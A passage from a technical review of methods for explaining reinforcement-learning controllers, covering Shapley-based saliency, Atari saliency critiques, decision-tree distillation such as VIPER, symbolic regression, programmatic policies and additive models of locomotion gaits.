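over many randomly chosen groups $C$. A final correction divides any remaining difference equally among the features, so that the scores add up correctly.

Beechey and Şimşek compared the results with exact scores in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01, which for a probability means a typical error below 0.1. That could still matter when the scores are around 0.25. Errors in the first network's estimates also carried over to the second network, which was less accurate than when it learned from exact values. A faster version, which replaces the first network with a single randomly drawn state that matches the known readings, halved the training time and was as accurate as using exact values.

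Beechey and Şimşek then tried games with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training settled reliably after roughly a million updates, but nobody can calculate the exact scores for a game of that size. They say that the low training error in these games does not measure accuracy.

In another experiment, the explanation networks trained alongside a controller that was still learning. Their error rose sharply when the controller suddenly improved, unless they received at least ten updates for each controller update. Saliency scores tracked during training will therefore probably be least reliable at the moment a runner discovers its backflip.

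All of these tests used discrete actions. Beechey and Şimşek expect torques to be easy to add and consider continuous states the harder problem, because recordings cover a continuous state space only sparsely. Two recorded moments of a HalfCheetah run will almost never have exactly the same pitch, so even the less demanding version needs a separate model of which readings tend to occur together.

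### The Atari tests

People can draw wrong explanations from accurate scores. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers were using saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that affect a network's output. They surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims in 11 of them about trained agents playing Atari games. In 40 of the claims, the researchers proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour instead of only identifying a bright region. Only 3 of the 46 claims had further experimental support, and for one of those the support was more saliency maps from extra runs.

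Atrey and colleagues tested three such explanations themselves. They changed the positions of objects inside the game and then used the game to draw the new image, which avoids the odd pictures produced by blurring or painting over the screen. They computed saliency in three ways, using gradients, blurring and the masking of whole objects.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps tend to be bright around it, but the network's response depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, as the bright region suggests, that region should have followed the tunnel when the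 wall moved, and it did not do so reliably.

In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues therefore altered the score display by resetting it to zero at intervals, showing random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down. The agent's rewards changed in every case, and the resets and random numbers clearly harmed its play. Yet the score's saliency followed almost the same pattern each time. Across the tests, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was no higher than 0.274. The maps correctly showed that the policy used the score display, but not which changes to it would harm play.

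The third explanation was that the agent notices enemies when they come close. People watching the maps had this impression, but the measurements did not support it. For one of the five enemies, distance and saliency had a modest correlation of −0.275 in recorded play, but this shrank to −0.028 when the researchers moved that enemy themselves.

One source of error largely disappears when a controller reads measurements such as joint angles instead of pixels. An Atari researcher must guess which object a patch of pixels represents, but an input labelled "body height" requires no such guess. Inferring that the controller is trying to stay low because its torque depends on height is still just as uncertain as inferring that an Atari agent is aiming at a tunnel because the tunnel is highlighted.

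The later work by Beechey and colleagues instead tests whether the scores fit their definitions and agree with what people know about simple games. In Minesweeper, for example, they found that unopened squares hiding mines had negative performance scores. They suspected that seeing such a square unopened made the agent more likely to open it. The behaviour scores supported this, but that only compares one set of Shapley values with another. The researchers did not change the board to see what the agent would do.

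### Driving and flying

Two applications to continuous control differ in how thoroughly their scores were checked. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering used DDPG to train the driver of a simulated car on a single-lane road. The driver's only action ranges from −1 (hardest braking) to 1 (hardest acceleration). The seven observation features are the car's speed, its previous acceleration, the current speed limit, and the values and distances of the next two limits, which the car can detect up to 150 metres ahead.

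Liessner and colleagues calculated SHAP values along a test route. At 270 metres, shortly after the speed limit had risen, the car accelerated as hard as it could. The average action was 0.08, the current speed limit added 1.45, and the other six features together subtracted about 0.53, which gives an action of 1. They reasonably concluded that the car was accelerating mainly because of the high limit.

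Their conclusion about the second upcoming limit is weaker. They suggested that this limit was less important to the controller because it had little effect on the action. But its distance reading stayed at 150 metres for the whole route, and the replacement values apparently came from the same route. If so, every replacement was also 150 metres, and the reading had to score zero however strongly the policy would react to a different distance. A route with two changes of limit close together would be a fair test.

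SHAP also treats the features as independent, as Beechey and colleagues point out. On this route the second upcoming limit always equaled the first, so replacing only one would give the policy a pair of readings that never occurred on the route.

Liessner and colleagues judged the scores by whether they matched what people know about driving. For instance, low speed encouraged acceleration, and a lower speed limit just ahead encouraged braking. They did not change a reading or the road to see whether the car responded as the scores implied. Matching expectations is some evidence that the scores are right when the controller drives in an ordinary way, but it is a poor test when the strategy is unusual, because people's expectations don't cover it.

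*Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Increase Transparency of Reinforcement Learning* (van Zijl, 2022) provides a stronger check, from flight control. It studies a controller that flies a simulated Cessna Citation jet and keeps learning during the flight, so there is no single fixed policy to explain. Van Zijl therefore looked for stretches in which the network's weights hardly changed and calculated SHAP values separately for each stretch. The relation between the readings and the control movements was close to linear. Van Zijl then built a controller from these linear relations and flew it on the same simulated mission as the original.

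This tests the explanation, because a seriously wrong formula should make the aircraft fly differently. But it doesn't show which of two linked sensors the original controller used, since policies A and B in the pitch and height example would produce identical flights as long as the two readings changed together.

### What saliency cannot show about the reward

The behaviour scores depend on the policy's actions and on the states that supply the missing readings. The calculation does not use the reward. If two rewards produced the same policy in the same environment, every behaviour score would be the same for both.

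SHAP values do not show which reward term, if any, led the controller to respond to an observation as it does. In the driving example, acceleration in the previous step tended to increase acceleration in the current one. Liessner and colleagues attributed this to the reward's penalty for jerk (sudden changes in acceleration), and they may be right. But the road also changes little from one step to the next, so the previous acceleration is a good guide to the current one even without a penalty, and the separate penalty for energy use might encourage steady driving too. Training several drivers without the jerk penalty could distinguish between these explanations.

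Performance scores do take the reward into account, but only to measure how much a reading helps the existing policy. They might show that the upside-down runner would get less reward without its tilt reading, but they would not show whether a posture term in the reward would have kept it on its feet. A runner trained with no posture term and one trained with a posture term too small to matter could end up with the same gait and the same saliency scores, although increasing the term's weight might be enough to fix the second.

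## What does a decision tree copied from the controller reveal?

A decision tree gives a rule connecting the body's tilt to the torque at the back thigh, while a saliency score may show only that the torque depends on the tilt. The tree tests the observation one feature at a time, for example whether the tilt is above 2.5 radians, and each result leads to another test or to a *leaf*, which holds an action. Anyone can follow the path for a given state and see which tests produced the torque. But the tree is a copy, and its rules may differ from the original policy's even where the two act alike.

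### Imitating recorded actions

The simplest method is to let the policy run the machine for some episodes, record each observation with the action that followed, and fit a tree to these pairs. The usual fitting algorithm, CART, tries every feature and threshold, keeps the test that best separates the different actions, and repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. It never revises an earlier test. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, points out that this step-by-step search often leads to suboptimal trees.

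When the tree controls the machine, an error that takes it outside the recorded states tends to lead to more errors. Suppose that the tree makes such an error with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and never recovers. In an episode of $T$ steps, the expected number of steps lost is about

$$\tfrac12\,\varepsilon\,T^2.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $T=1{,}000$, that is 50 steps. A tree that recovered at once would lose only 0.1 steps per episode on average.

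DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects data from the tree's own runs. The tree controls the machine, and the original policy labels each state the tree reaches with the action it would have taken there. The tree is then refitted to the old and new data together. These labels are very easy to obtain because the policy is a network that gives an action for any observation.

### How VIPER chooses its training states

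Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extended DAgger so that it would produce smaller trees. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current tree and record the states it visits. The first round uses the original policy, since there is no tree yet.
2. Label each state with the original policy's action, and add it to the states from earlier rounds.
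3. Draw a training set from the whole collection, favouring states where a wrong action would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree with CART.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best in tests. In step 3 the chance of drawing a state is proportional to

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the expected return under the original policy and the second term is the value of the worst available action. Suppose the three moves in Pong have Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 9.8 while the ball is far away. The weight is 0.2, because the choice hardly matters. If the values are 10, 2 and 0 just before the ball reaches the paddle, the weight is 10, and VIPER draws this state 50 times as often.

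Bastani and colleagues use an invented corridor to show why counting matching actions isn't enough to judge a copied policy. The largest reward is through a door just before the left end, and a slightly smaller reward is at the right end. A policy that always goes left matches the best policy in every state it visits except at the door, which it passes, so it gets no reward. A policy that always goes right gets nearly the full reward, even though it disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere.

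The weights also improve the theoretical guarantee. In tasks where one wrong action can forfeit all later reward, DAgger's bound on total loss grows with $T^2$. With the weights, the bound grows only with $T$, provided the copy is accurate in the critical states. The proof assumes a convex loss function, which decision trees lack, so VIPER is a heuristic for trees.

In a version of Atari Pong with three actions and seven observation features, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (tests and leaves) for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. But in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found that the two methods performed about equally well at any given tree size in their version of Pong. They suggest that their Q-function may have been inaccurate, or that their more flexible tests or their way of limiting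 tree size made the weights unnecessary. The benefit of weighting is therefore uncertain even for discrete actions.

### Weighting states when the actions are torques

VIPER's weight does not carry over directly to continuous control. Finding the minimum Q-value requires a search over all combinations of six real numbers, and the Q-function is likely to be least reliable for extreme torques that the controller seldom tried in training. The worst action is also a poor guide to the tree's likely errors, because a tree that imitates torques usually gets them slightly wrong, whereas a wrong move in Pong may well be the worst of the three.

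The cost of the tree's own action is more relevant. If $\hat\pi$ is the tree, this is

$$V(s)-Q\bigl(s,\hat\pi(s)\bigr).$$

Bastani and colleagues prove that the average of this cost over the states the tree visits, multiplied by $T$, equals the reward the tree loses compared with the original. This average is hard to estimate, though. Their HalfCheetah tree earned 4,014 and the original earned 4,189, a difference of about 0.18 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the original's Q-values would be around 420, so a learned Q-function would need to be accurate to about 0.04% to detect the average cost.

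*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) uses the original controller's Q-function in this way for continuous control. The copy assigns each state to the nearest of several reference states, each with its own linear function for the action, so it isn't strictly a tree. The algorithm adds reference states where $Q(s,\hat\pi(s))$, the Q-value of the copy's own action, is lowest. However, it doesn't subtract this value from $V(s)$, so a state can rank low because the machine is already in a bad situation, even if the copy's action is exactly right. Kohler and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every state equal weight when the actions are continuous.

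### Leaves and tests for continuous control

The leaves of a tree for continuous control can hold constants or functions. With constant leaves, a HalfCheetah tree stores six torques in each leaf, so a tree with 100 leaves can produce only 100 different combinations of torques. Linear leaves compute each torque as a weighted sum of the observation features plus a constant. This gives smoother control but makes each leaf much harder to read, since a HalfCheetah leaf contains 108 numbers.

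Linear leaves work very well on simple machines. Bastani and colleagues copied a conventional controller that balances a pole on a cart by applying a continuous force. Their tree needed only one test and two linear leaves to get a perfect score. They also proved that the tree returns the pole to upright if it starts within a small region around that position.

The leaves can also hold nonlinear formulas. Mitrai (2025), in *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees*, compared types of leaf on a chemical reactor with one observation (a concentration) and one continuous action (a flow rate). The original controller used model predictive control, which plans ahead with equations, rather than reinforcement learning. At a depth of two tests, the mean error was 0.06 with nonlinear leaves and 1.87 with constants. But one of the accurate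 leaves could easily make a reader think the controller was still responding to concentration when concentrations were high. The correct flow there is a constant 75 litres per minute, yet the leaf contains three terms that vary with concentration, and their changes almost cancel.

Changing the tests can also make a tree smaller. An ordinary test compares one feature with a threshold. A rule such as "push if the angle plus the speed is above 1" has a diagonal boundary in a plot of angle against speed, which ordinary tests can only approximate with a staircase. Kohler and colleagues let the tree test the difference between any two features, and on Atari games these tests were essential for matching the original policies. Deproost and colleagues warn that diagonal boundaries are harder to read. In Atari, the difference between two horizontal positions is a distance, but the difference between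 a joint angle and a joint speed has no obvious meaning.

### Vibration introduced by the tree

Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, report what constant leaves do to the movement of a machine. Their master's project used a simulated pole on a cart, with a continuous force between −3 and 3. They added noise to the original policy's actions while recording, so that the data would include recoveries from near-falls. They also gave the tree an extra feature,

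$$u=\theta+K_d\,\dot\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the pole's angle, $\dot\theta$ is its angular speed and $K_d$ is a constant. Engineers have long used this combination to balance things, and a single test on $u$ gives a diagonal boundary.

A tree at most seven tests deep kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, matching the original controller by that measure. The original held the pole almost still and adjusted the force smoothly. The tree, which at that depth could have at most 128 force levels, rapidly switched the direction of its push, and the pole swung back and forth between two angles. One would expect this if no leaf supplies the small force needed near upright, because the pole then drifts until it crosses a threshold and the tree pushes it too hard the other way.

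The paper doesn't report how many force levels the tree used or how often it changed direction. Its figure for the remaining error is also unreliable, because the paper gives a swing of about ±0.5 radians and a failure limit of ±0.209 radians, which can't both be right if every episode lasted to the end.

Vibration is sometimes the unusual strategy itself, as with the simulated creatures that swam by twitching small body parts. An engineer who watched only the tree could therefore attribute its chattering to the original controller, when the constant leaves had introduced it. The tree's success with $u$ doesn't show that the network computes anything like it, since Al-Tamari and Kadour chose the feature themselves.

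### The size of an accurate tree

Trees for walking and running machines tend to be far larger than trees for simple tasks. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied ten existing controllers into trees with up to 1,024 leaves (2,047 nodes). The table compares some of their results with those of Bastani and colleagues.

| Task | Actions | Tree size | Score: tree / original | Source |
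|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 2 choices | 3 nodes | 200 / 200 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Atari Pong | 3 choices | 769 nodes | 21 / 21 | Bastani and colleagues |
| HalfCheetah | Continuous | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 / 4,189 | Bastani and colleagues |
| HalfCheetah | Continuous | Up to 1,024 leaves | 5,023 / 8,898 | Ringer and Tokic |
| Walker2d | Continuous | Up to 1,024 leaves | 1,815 / 3,917 | Ringer and Tokic |
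| Swimmer | Continuous | Up to 1,024 leaves | 355 / 355 | Ringer and Tokic |

The two HalfCheetah rows concern different original controllers, so they don't isolate the effect of tree size. Still, nobody could read either tree from top to bottom, and the smaller one lost over 40% of the original controller's score. Kohler and colleagues report that their compact trees matched the original on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed on Walker2d and Hopper. Their HalfCheetah claim is hard to reconcile with Ringer and Tokic's later result, which used a large tree and built on the same distillation method. Tests on pairs of features may account for some of the difference.

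Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, measured how the agreement between decision trees and the networks they copy grows with tree size. Their controllers guide a team of drones on a grid, and each drone chooses among five discrete actions. Trees of depth 10 matched 91.2% of the networks' actions. Trees of depth 15 matched 97.9%, with about 1,800 internal nodes (tests) per drone. Trees of depth 20 had about 4,200 internal nodes per drone but matched only 98.3%. These figures depended on features that Farooq and Iqbal designed, such as the distance to the nearest target. Trees of depth 15 that used only the raw observations matched 78.2%.

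A tree of depth 15 is still useful for examining one decision, because any path through it has at most 15 tests. For auditing, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting a subtree of 8 to 15 nodes by following the paths that lead to collisions. An engineer could do the same for the moments when a runner begins to flip over. However, each path covers only one time step, and Yasui and colleagues argue that relating inputs to outputs one step at a time cannot adequately explain locomotion.

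Some researchers optimise a small tree directly for reward. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, found that imitation wastes part of a small tree on states that the tree never reaches. Their method produced trees with seven tests that came close to the best possible score in 8 of 13 small problems with discrete actions. But a tree optimised for reward is a new controller. If the original wiggles along on its back, the new one might run on its feet, and its rules would not explain the wiggle.

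Pruning for reward carries the same risk. Ringer and Tokic removed the least-visited nodes from their trees and kept each change only if the reward stayed high enough. They did not require the pruned tree to keep acting like the original controller. Even before pruning, their tree for LunarLander with discrete actions scored 233, while the original controller scored 149. They suggest that the simpler tree generalised better. A tree that lands so much better than the controller might be a good replacement for it, but it is a doubtful guide to how the controller lands.

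### Can the tree's rules be read back into the policy?

Kohler and colleagues unintentionally provide an unusually clear test case. They used a decision tree to copy a human expert's rule for fertilising maize in a crop simulator. As they describe it, the rule goes by the calendar, applying 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The tree reproduced the expert's actions with 100% accuracy. Yet only two of its five tests involve the number of days, and each subtracts it from a nitrogen reading. The other three compare nitrogen with grain weight, growth stage and biomass.

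The likely reason is that all these quantities change together as the crop grows, so several of them can stand in for the date. An agricultural specialist confirmed that the features the tree relied on made agronomic sense, but someone who knew only the tree would have thought that the expert it had copied was monitoring the crop's biomass. The same ambiguity arises in a running machine when pitch and height rise and fall together. CART would choose whichever feature separated the recorded torques slightly better, without indicating that the other was almost as good.

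Rare states are a second source of error. Suppose a runner takes 20 steps to flip onto its back and then wiggles along for 980. A tree that copied the wiggle perfectly but got every action of the flip wrong would still match 98% of the actions, even though the flip is what an engineer most wants to explain.

Weighting states by value won't always help. Hopper dives at the end of a timed episode, when almost no reward remains, so even the worst action loses little. VIPER's rule, suitably adapted, would give those states low weights, and pruning for reward could remove the dive. Ringer and Tokic found that some rarely visited nodes were crucial to the reward, and their safeguard protects those nodes, but not a rare, odd-looking action that earns little reward.

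Farooq and Iqbal show that a tree's errors can be concentrated in certain situations. At 97.9% agreement, a drone's tree differs from its network about four times in a 200-step episode. Of these disagreements, 68% occurred where at least three other drones were within communication range, and only 7% occurred close to a possible collision. The trees therefore gave a close estimate of the chance of a collision, 0.3% against 0.2% when the networks ran. Their estimate of the chance of capturing every target was further off, at 43.8% against 48.2%. Farooq and Iqbal also derived a worst-case limit on how far the collision figures could differ, but with these numbers it permits a probability of 4.2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

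A tree can also have faults of its own. Bastani and colleagues copied a controller for a simplified Pong with three discrete actions into a 31-node tree, which played perfectly in their test runs. They then checked all permitted starting states mathematically and found one near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that state.

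A tree can give a clue to the cause of a strategy when the relevant environment feature appears in the observation. If a tree copied from the Hopper controller tested the time remaining just before the dive, an engineer would have good reason to suspect the time limit. HalfCheetah's lack of a fall rule can't appear as a test in any tree, because no observation feature represents it. The tests also don't show which reward term made a rule worth learning.

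### Checking a tree before trusting it

An engineer can measure the tree's fidelity separately on the states where the strategy begins. For the upside-down runner, the engineer would record the first second or so of many episodes, keep those states out of the tree's training data, and compare the tree's torques with the policy's. If the error is much larger on these states than during the steady wiggle, the tree needs more examples of the flip before its rules for the flip can be trusted.

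Refitting the tree shows how much the features it uses depend on chance. The engineer draws, say, 20 new sets of recordings from the original collection and fits a tree to each. Drawing whole episodes is better than drawing single steps, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical and would make the trees look more consistent than they are. If 11 trees begin with pitch and 9 with height, the data do not favour either explanation. If all 20 begin with pitch, the result is stable, but pitch could still be a stand-in for height that fits slightly better every time. To find out, the engineer needs a situation where pitch and height do not vary together.

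The tree should also run the machine from the same starting states as the original policy. The engineer should compare their behaviour directly, including how often the runner flips, how soon it does so, and how fast its legs move afterwards, because a runner on its feet and a runner on its back could earn similar rewards. If the tree fails to reproduce the strategy, the engineer can locate the problem by letting the original policy perform the flip and then handing control to the tree. If the wiggle continues, the tree has copied the steady gait but not the flip that leads into it.

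## What does a formula or short program copied from the controller reveal?

Decision trees that copy controllers for running robots grow large partly because they approximate smooth torques with many small steps, whereas a formula can describe a smooth torque in one line. Researchers have also copied controllers into short programs and into sums of curves, one for each observation feature. An engineer can work out the action by hand from any of these, but each is still a copy, so its fidelity needs checking, as a tree's does.

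### Searching for a formula

*Symbolic regression* looks for a formula that fits recorded observations and actions. The engineer chooses the permitted operations, such as addition, multiplication and sine, and the search combines them with observation features and constants. Many versions use a genetic algorithm, which starts with random formulas, keeps those that fit best, and makes new ones by altering them or swapping their parts. A long enough formula can fit almost anything, so the search also has to penalise length. One way is to minimise

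$$\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\bigl(f(o_t)-a_t\bigr)^2+\lambda\,\ell(f),$$

where $\ell(f)$ counts the operations, features and constants in the formula $f$, and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one.

Suppose that a torque equals the sine of the body's tilt $\theta$, and that the recordings cover tilts evenly from −1 to 1 radian.

| Formula | Length | Typical error | Torque at half a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
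| $\theta$ | 1 | 0.061 | 3.14 |
| $\theta-\theta^3/6$ | 6 | 0.0025 | −2.03 |
| $\sin\theta$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the engineer lets the search use sine, it should find the right formula. Otherwise, it picks the cubic when $\lambda$ is below about 0.0007 and plain $\theta$ when $\lambda$ is higher. The cubic fits the recordings almost perfectly, but it is badly wrong for a runner on its back, and nothing in the policy corresponds to its cubed term.

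Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied symbolic regression to a controller that divides a mobile network's radio capacity among groups of users. The actions are continuous, though no machine moves. A neural network proposed formulas one symbol at a time, and the search discarded any that were too deeply nested. To illustrate the kind of result they wanted, they give

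$$\text{share}=\frac{\log(1+\text{backlog})}{\text{load}},$$

so a group gets more capacity as its queue grows and less as the whole cell gets busier. The complete system earned 78% of the original controller's reward. But "backlog" and "load" are not raw measurements here. Small neural networks calculate them, and a separate safety step can change the formula's answer afterwards, so anyone who reads only the formula is skipping two parts of the controller.

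### A racing driver in a few lines

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for whole programs, with conditions as well as arithmetic. They used TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with 29 sensors and two continuous actions, steering and acceleration. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a neural network to drive, using DDPG.
2. Find several programs that act like the network on a recorded lap, and start from the one that earns the most reward.
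3. Let the program drive a lap, and add the states it reaches to the recordings, as DAgger does.
4. Try programs of similar structure, tune their constants, and keep the one closest to the network.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

The engineer also supplies a *sketch*, which limits the form of the program. Verma and colleagues permitted only PID controllers and conditions for switching between them. A PID controller is a standard engineering device that adds three corrections, based on the current error, the sum of recent errors, and how fast the reading is changing.

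On a track called Aalborg, the search produced this acceleration program, shown here in simpler notation:

```
if position is between -0.001 and 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40
acceleration =  3.97 * (target - rpm)
             +  0.01 * (sum of the last five values of target - rpm)
             + 48.79 * (previous rpm - rpm)
```

The condition sets the target engine speed, on a scale from 0 to 1, to 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track (position 0) and to 0.40 otherwise. The 3.97 line presses the accelerator harder the further the engine speed is below its target. At a steady 0.30, away from the middle, it contributes about 0.40, and the 0.01 line adds only 0.005. The last line opposes changes in engine speed. If the speed is rising by 0.01 per reading, this line subtracts 0.49, which brings the total slightly below zero.

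This is close to a cruise control for the engine. The program has no input for a bend ahead, so the car cannot slow down before reaching one. The condition has little effect, despite looking important in the program, because it applies only in a very narrow strip of road and changes the acceleration by about 0.16. When Verma and colleagues searched for programs without conditions, the lap time rose from 2:38.87 to 2:45.13 on Aalborg, but by only 0.04 seconds on an easier track.

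This program drives too differently from the network to serve as an account of how the network drives. The network lapped Aalborg in 1:49.66, and the program took 45% longer. The network's steering also varied more than three times as much as the program's. On four tracks that neither had seen in training, the network crashed every time and the program always finished. The program may well be the better driver for some purposes, but if the network's jerky steering were the unusual strategy, the program could not explain it, because it doesn't steer that way.

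Verma and colleagues imposed the PID form through a sketch, a template for the program, so the form is not a discovery about the network. Without the sketch, a twelve-hour search found no program that could finish a lap. The network apparently uses only the current observation, whereas the program uses up to five past readings, so they can't be doing the same calculation.

One finding about the program also applies in part to the network. The program's acceleration and steering depend on only two sensors, engine speed and track position. When Verma and colleagues blocked those sensors half the time, the network crashed after 21 metres on the easier track, compared with 1,976 metres for the program. So the network either relies on at least one of the two sensors or cannot cope with blank readings from them. Verma and colleagues did not block the other 27 sensors for comparison.

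### One curve for each feature

An *additive model* calculates each torque as a constant plus a separate contribution from every observation feature:

$$a_j=b_j+f_{j1}(o_1)+f_{j2}(o_2)+\dots+f_{j,17}(o_{17}).$$

An engineer can plot each $f_{ji}$ as a curve, though HalfCheetah needs 102 of them. For example, the curve for tilt might be flat near upright and steep beyond 0.5 radians, which would mean the controller ignores small tilts and corrects large ones.

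Additive models miss effects that depend on two features together. If a torque is the product of two readings that vary independently around zero, its average at any value of either reading is zero. Both curves therefore come out flat, even though the two readings fully determine the torque. An *explainable boosting machine*, or EBM, builds its curves from many small decision trees and can add a surface for a pair of features where this helps.

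Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, compared these models with formulas on a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. They trained one network each for walking, trotting, pacing and bounding, with about 205 hours of simulated practice per gait. The networks output continuous target positions for the joints. Acero and Li then used ten minutes of simulated movement to make three copies of each network: an EBM, a *gradient boosting machine* (a sum of small decision trees that is not limited to one or two features at a time), and a set of formulas found by symbolic regression.

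During the copying, the network and the copy took turns controlling the robot, and the network took control less often as the copy improved. The gaits were unstable with the usual relabelling loop alone. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's actions that each copy reproduces on states held back for testing.

| Copy | Walk | Trot | Pace | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.979 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.964 |
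| Gradient boosting | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.975 | 0.954 |
| Formulas | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.656 |

The EBM and gradient boosting copies both kept the robot moving for whole episodes when they ran it alone. They earned about 3% more reward than the network at trotting, 2% more at pacing and nearly 7% more at bounding, and the gradient boosting copy earned over 10% more at walking. Acero and Li attribute this mostly to better tracking of the commanded speed and turning rate. With the formulas alone, the robot took no more than a couple of strides. The formulas worked well when the network took every second action, which suggests that frequent corrections can make a poor copy look good.

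Acero and Li report that the two good copies differ in which observations matter most, though both reproduce over 95% of the variation and can run the robot. An engineer with only one copy would have no indication of this. The rankings from the gradient boosting copies are also less informative than they look, because the top feature for a joint is usually a previous command to the same or another joint. At 50 commands per second, the next command will be close to the last one whatever the controller is responding to.

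In the trotting EBM, the command to the front left hip depends on the hind right thigh, mainly when that thigh's previous command and its actual position have opposite signs. These two legs are diagonal partners, which move together in a trot. The front leg may be adjusting when its partner fails to reach the commanded position, but Acero and Li did not test this by holding the hind leg back.

In this experiment, the reason for each gait is already known because the reward contained rules for it. The observation included a marker for the current stage of those rules. This marker is often among the three most important features, so the copies indicate that the controller follows the stages. An engineer would still need the training code to learn that the reward defined those stages.

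### The phases of a stride

A single additive model for a whole run mixes moments when the controller behaves differently. A leg in the air and a leg on the ground may need opposite responses to the same tilt. Yasui and colleagues therefore divided the stride of their HalfCheetah runner into phases before fitting curves. The policy came from TD3, an improved version of DDPG.

They recorded five episodes of 1,000 steps and used a program called UMAP to place the 5,000 states on a flat map, with similar states close together. They then grouped neighbouring states, trying every number of groups from 2 to 20, and chose the number that made the next group easiest to predict. The measure was

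$$H_c=-\sum_i p_i\sum_j P_{ij}\log P_{ij},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of states in group $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is the chance that the next state is in group $j$. It is zero if each group always leads to the same next group. The lowest value came with ten groups, which they numbered 0 to 9 and treated as phases.

The runner begins in the air with its limbs spread (phase 0), lands on the front leg (1), draws the rear leg in (2 and 3), leans back (4) and takes off again (5). From phase 5, it returned to phase 0 in 276 of 546 cases and went on to phase 6 in 244. In phases 6 to 9, the runner makes an extra bounce, landing on its rear leg or both legs and jumping again before returning to phase 0. From every other phase, it went to one particular phase in more than 70% of time steps. A full stride averages about eight time steps, or 0.4 seconds.

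In the additive model for phase 0, the torques depended strongly on body height, vertical speed and the thigh angles. Yasui and colleagues interpret this as timing the landing. While the rear leg drew in, the speed of the rear thigh mattered more. To explain why phase 5 sometimes led to phase 0 and sometimes to phase 6, they fitted a separate model to the phase 5 states that preceded each. Pitch speed, the rate at which the body tips forward or back, contributed much more in the states that led to phase 6. They conclude that the policy switches between the two strides according to this rotation.

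The data do not establish that conclusion. An average contribution depends on how much a reading varies as well as on how strongly the policy responds to it. Suppose a torque changes by 0.1 for each radian per second of pitch speed in both groups. If pitch speed typically varies by 1 radian per second in one group and by 3 in the other, the average contribution is three times as large in the second, even though the policy's rule is the same. The runner also leans further back in the air before the extra bounce. It may already be rotating too fast to land on its front leg, in which case the physics determines the branch and the policy only responds to it. Yasui and colleagues say the longer route seems to happen when the runner fails to get back to phase 0.

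The phase models are also fairly rough, with $R^2$ ranging from 0.61, when the front leg lands, to 0.90 in phase 5. Six of the ten were below 0.73, the level at which Acero and Li's best formulas could not keep a robot walking. The comparison is only suggestive because the machines differ, but Yasui and colleagues did not use their models to control the runner. They argue that a model can identify the important features without reproducing every torque. That may be true, but the fit is worst at landing, when a mistake could easily cause a fall.

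In *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026) extended the method in May to the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2D. They grouped moments by both the current and the next state and action, so that similar postures would be less likely to share a phase if what followed them differed. They also changed the rule for choosing the number of phases, because the old one could give a good score to a few large phases that the machine rarely left. Their new measure reaches 1 if the phase changes at every step and each phase is always followed by the same one.

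| Machine | Old method | New method | Phases, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.174 | 0.462 | 10.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.775 | 0.846 | 7.7 |
| Walker2D | 0.007 | 0.023 | 12.3 |

These are averages over ten seeds. On HalfCheetah, the old method now found an average of eight phases, with a spread of nearly two, so the ten phases found in the earlier study are not a fixed property of the gait. Walker2D's scores are tiny partly because its controller acts every 0.008 seconds, compared with every 0.05 seconds for HalfCheetah, so it usually stays in the same phase from one step to the next.

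Walker2D had also learned an odd gait, dragging one leg almost like a rod while the other pulled, kicked and landed. The finer phases show the working leg's cycle in more detail but do not indicate why the runner dragged the other leg. Yasui and colleagues fitted no additive models this time and left the interpretation for later work. They did not test an interpretation by intervention in either study, for instance by starting the runner in phase 5 with a different pitch speed and watching which stride followed.

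### Measuring readability without readers

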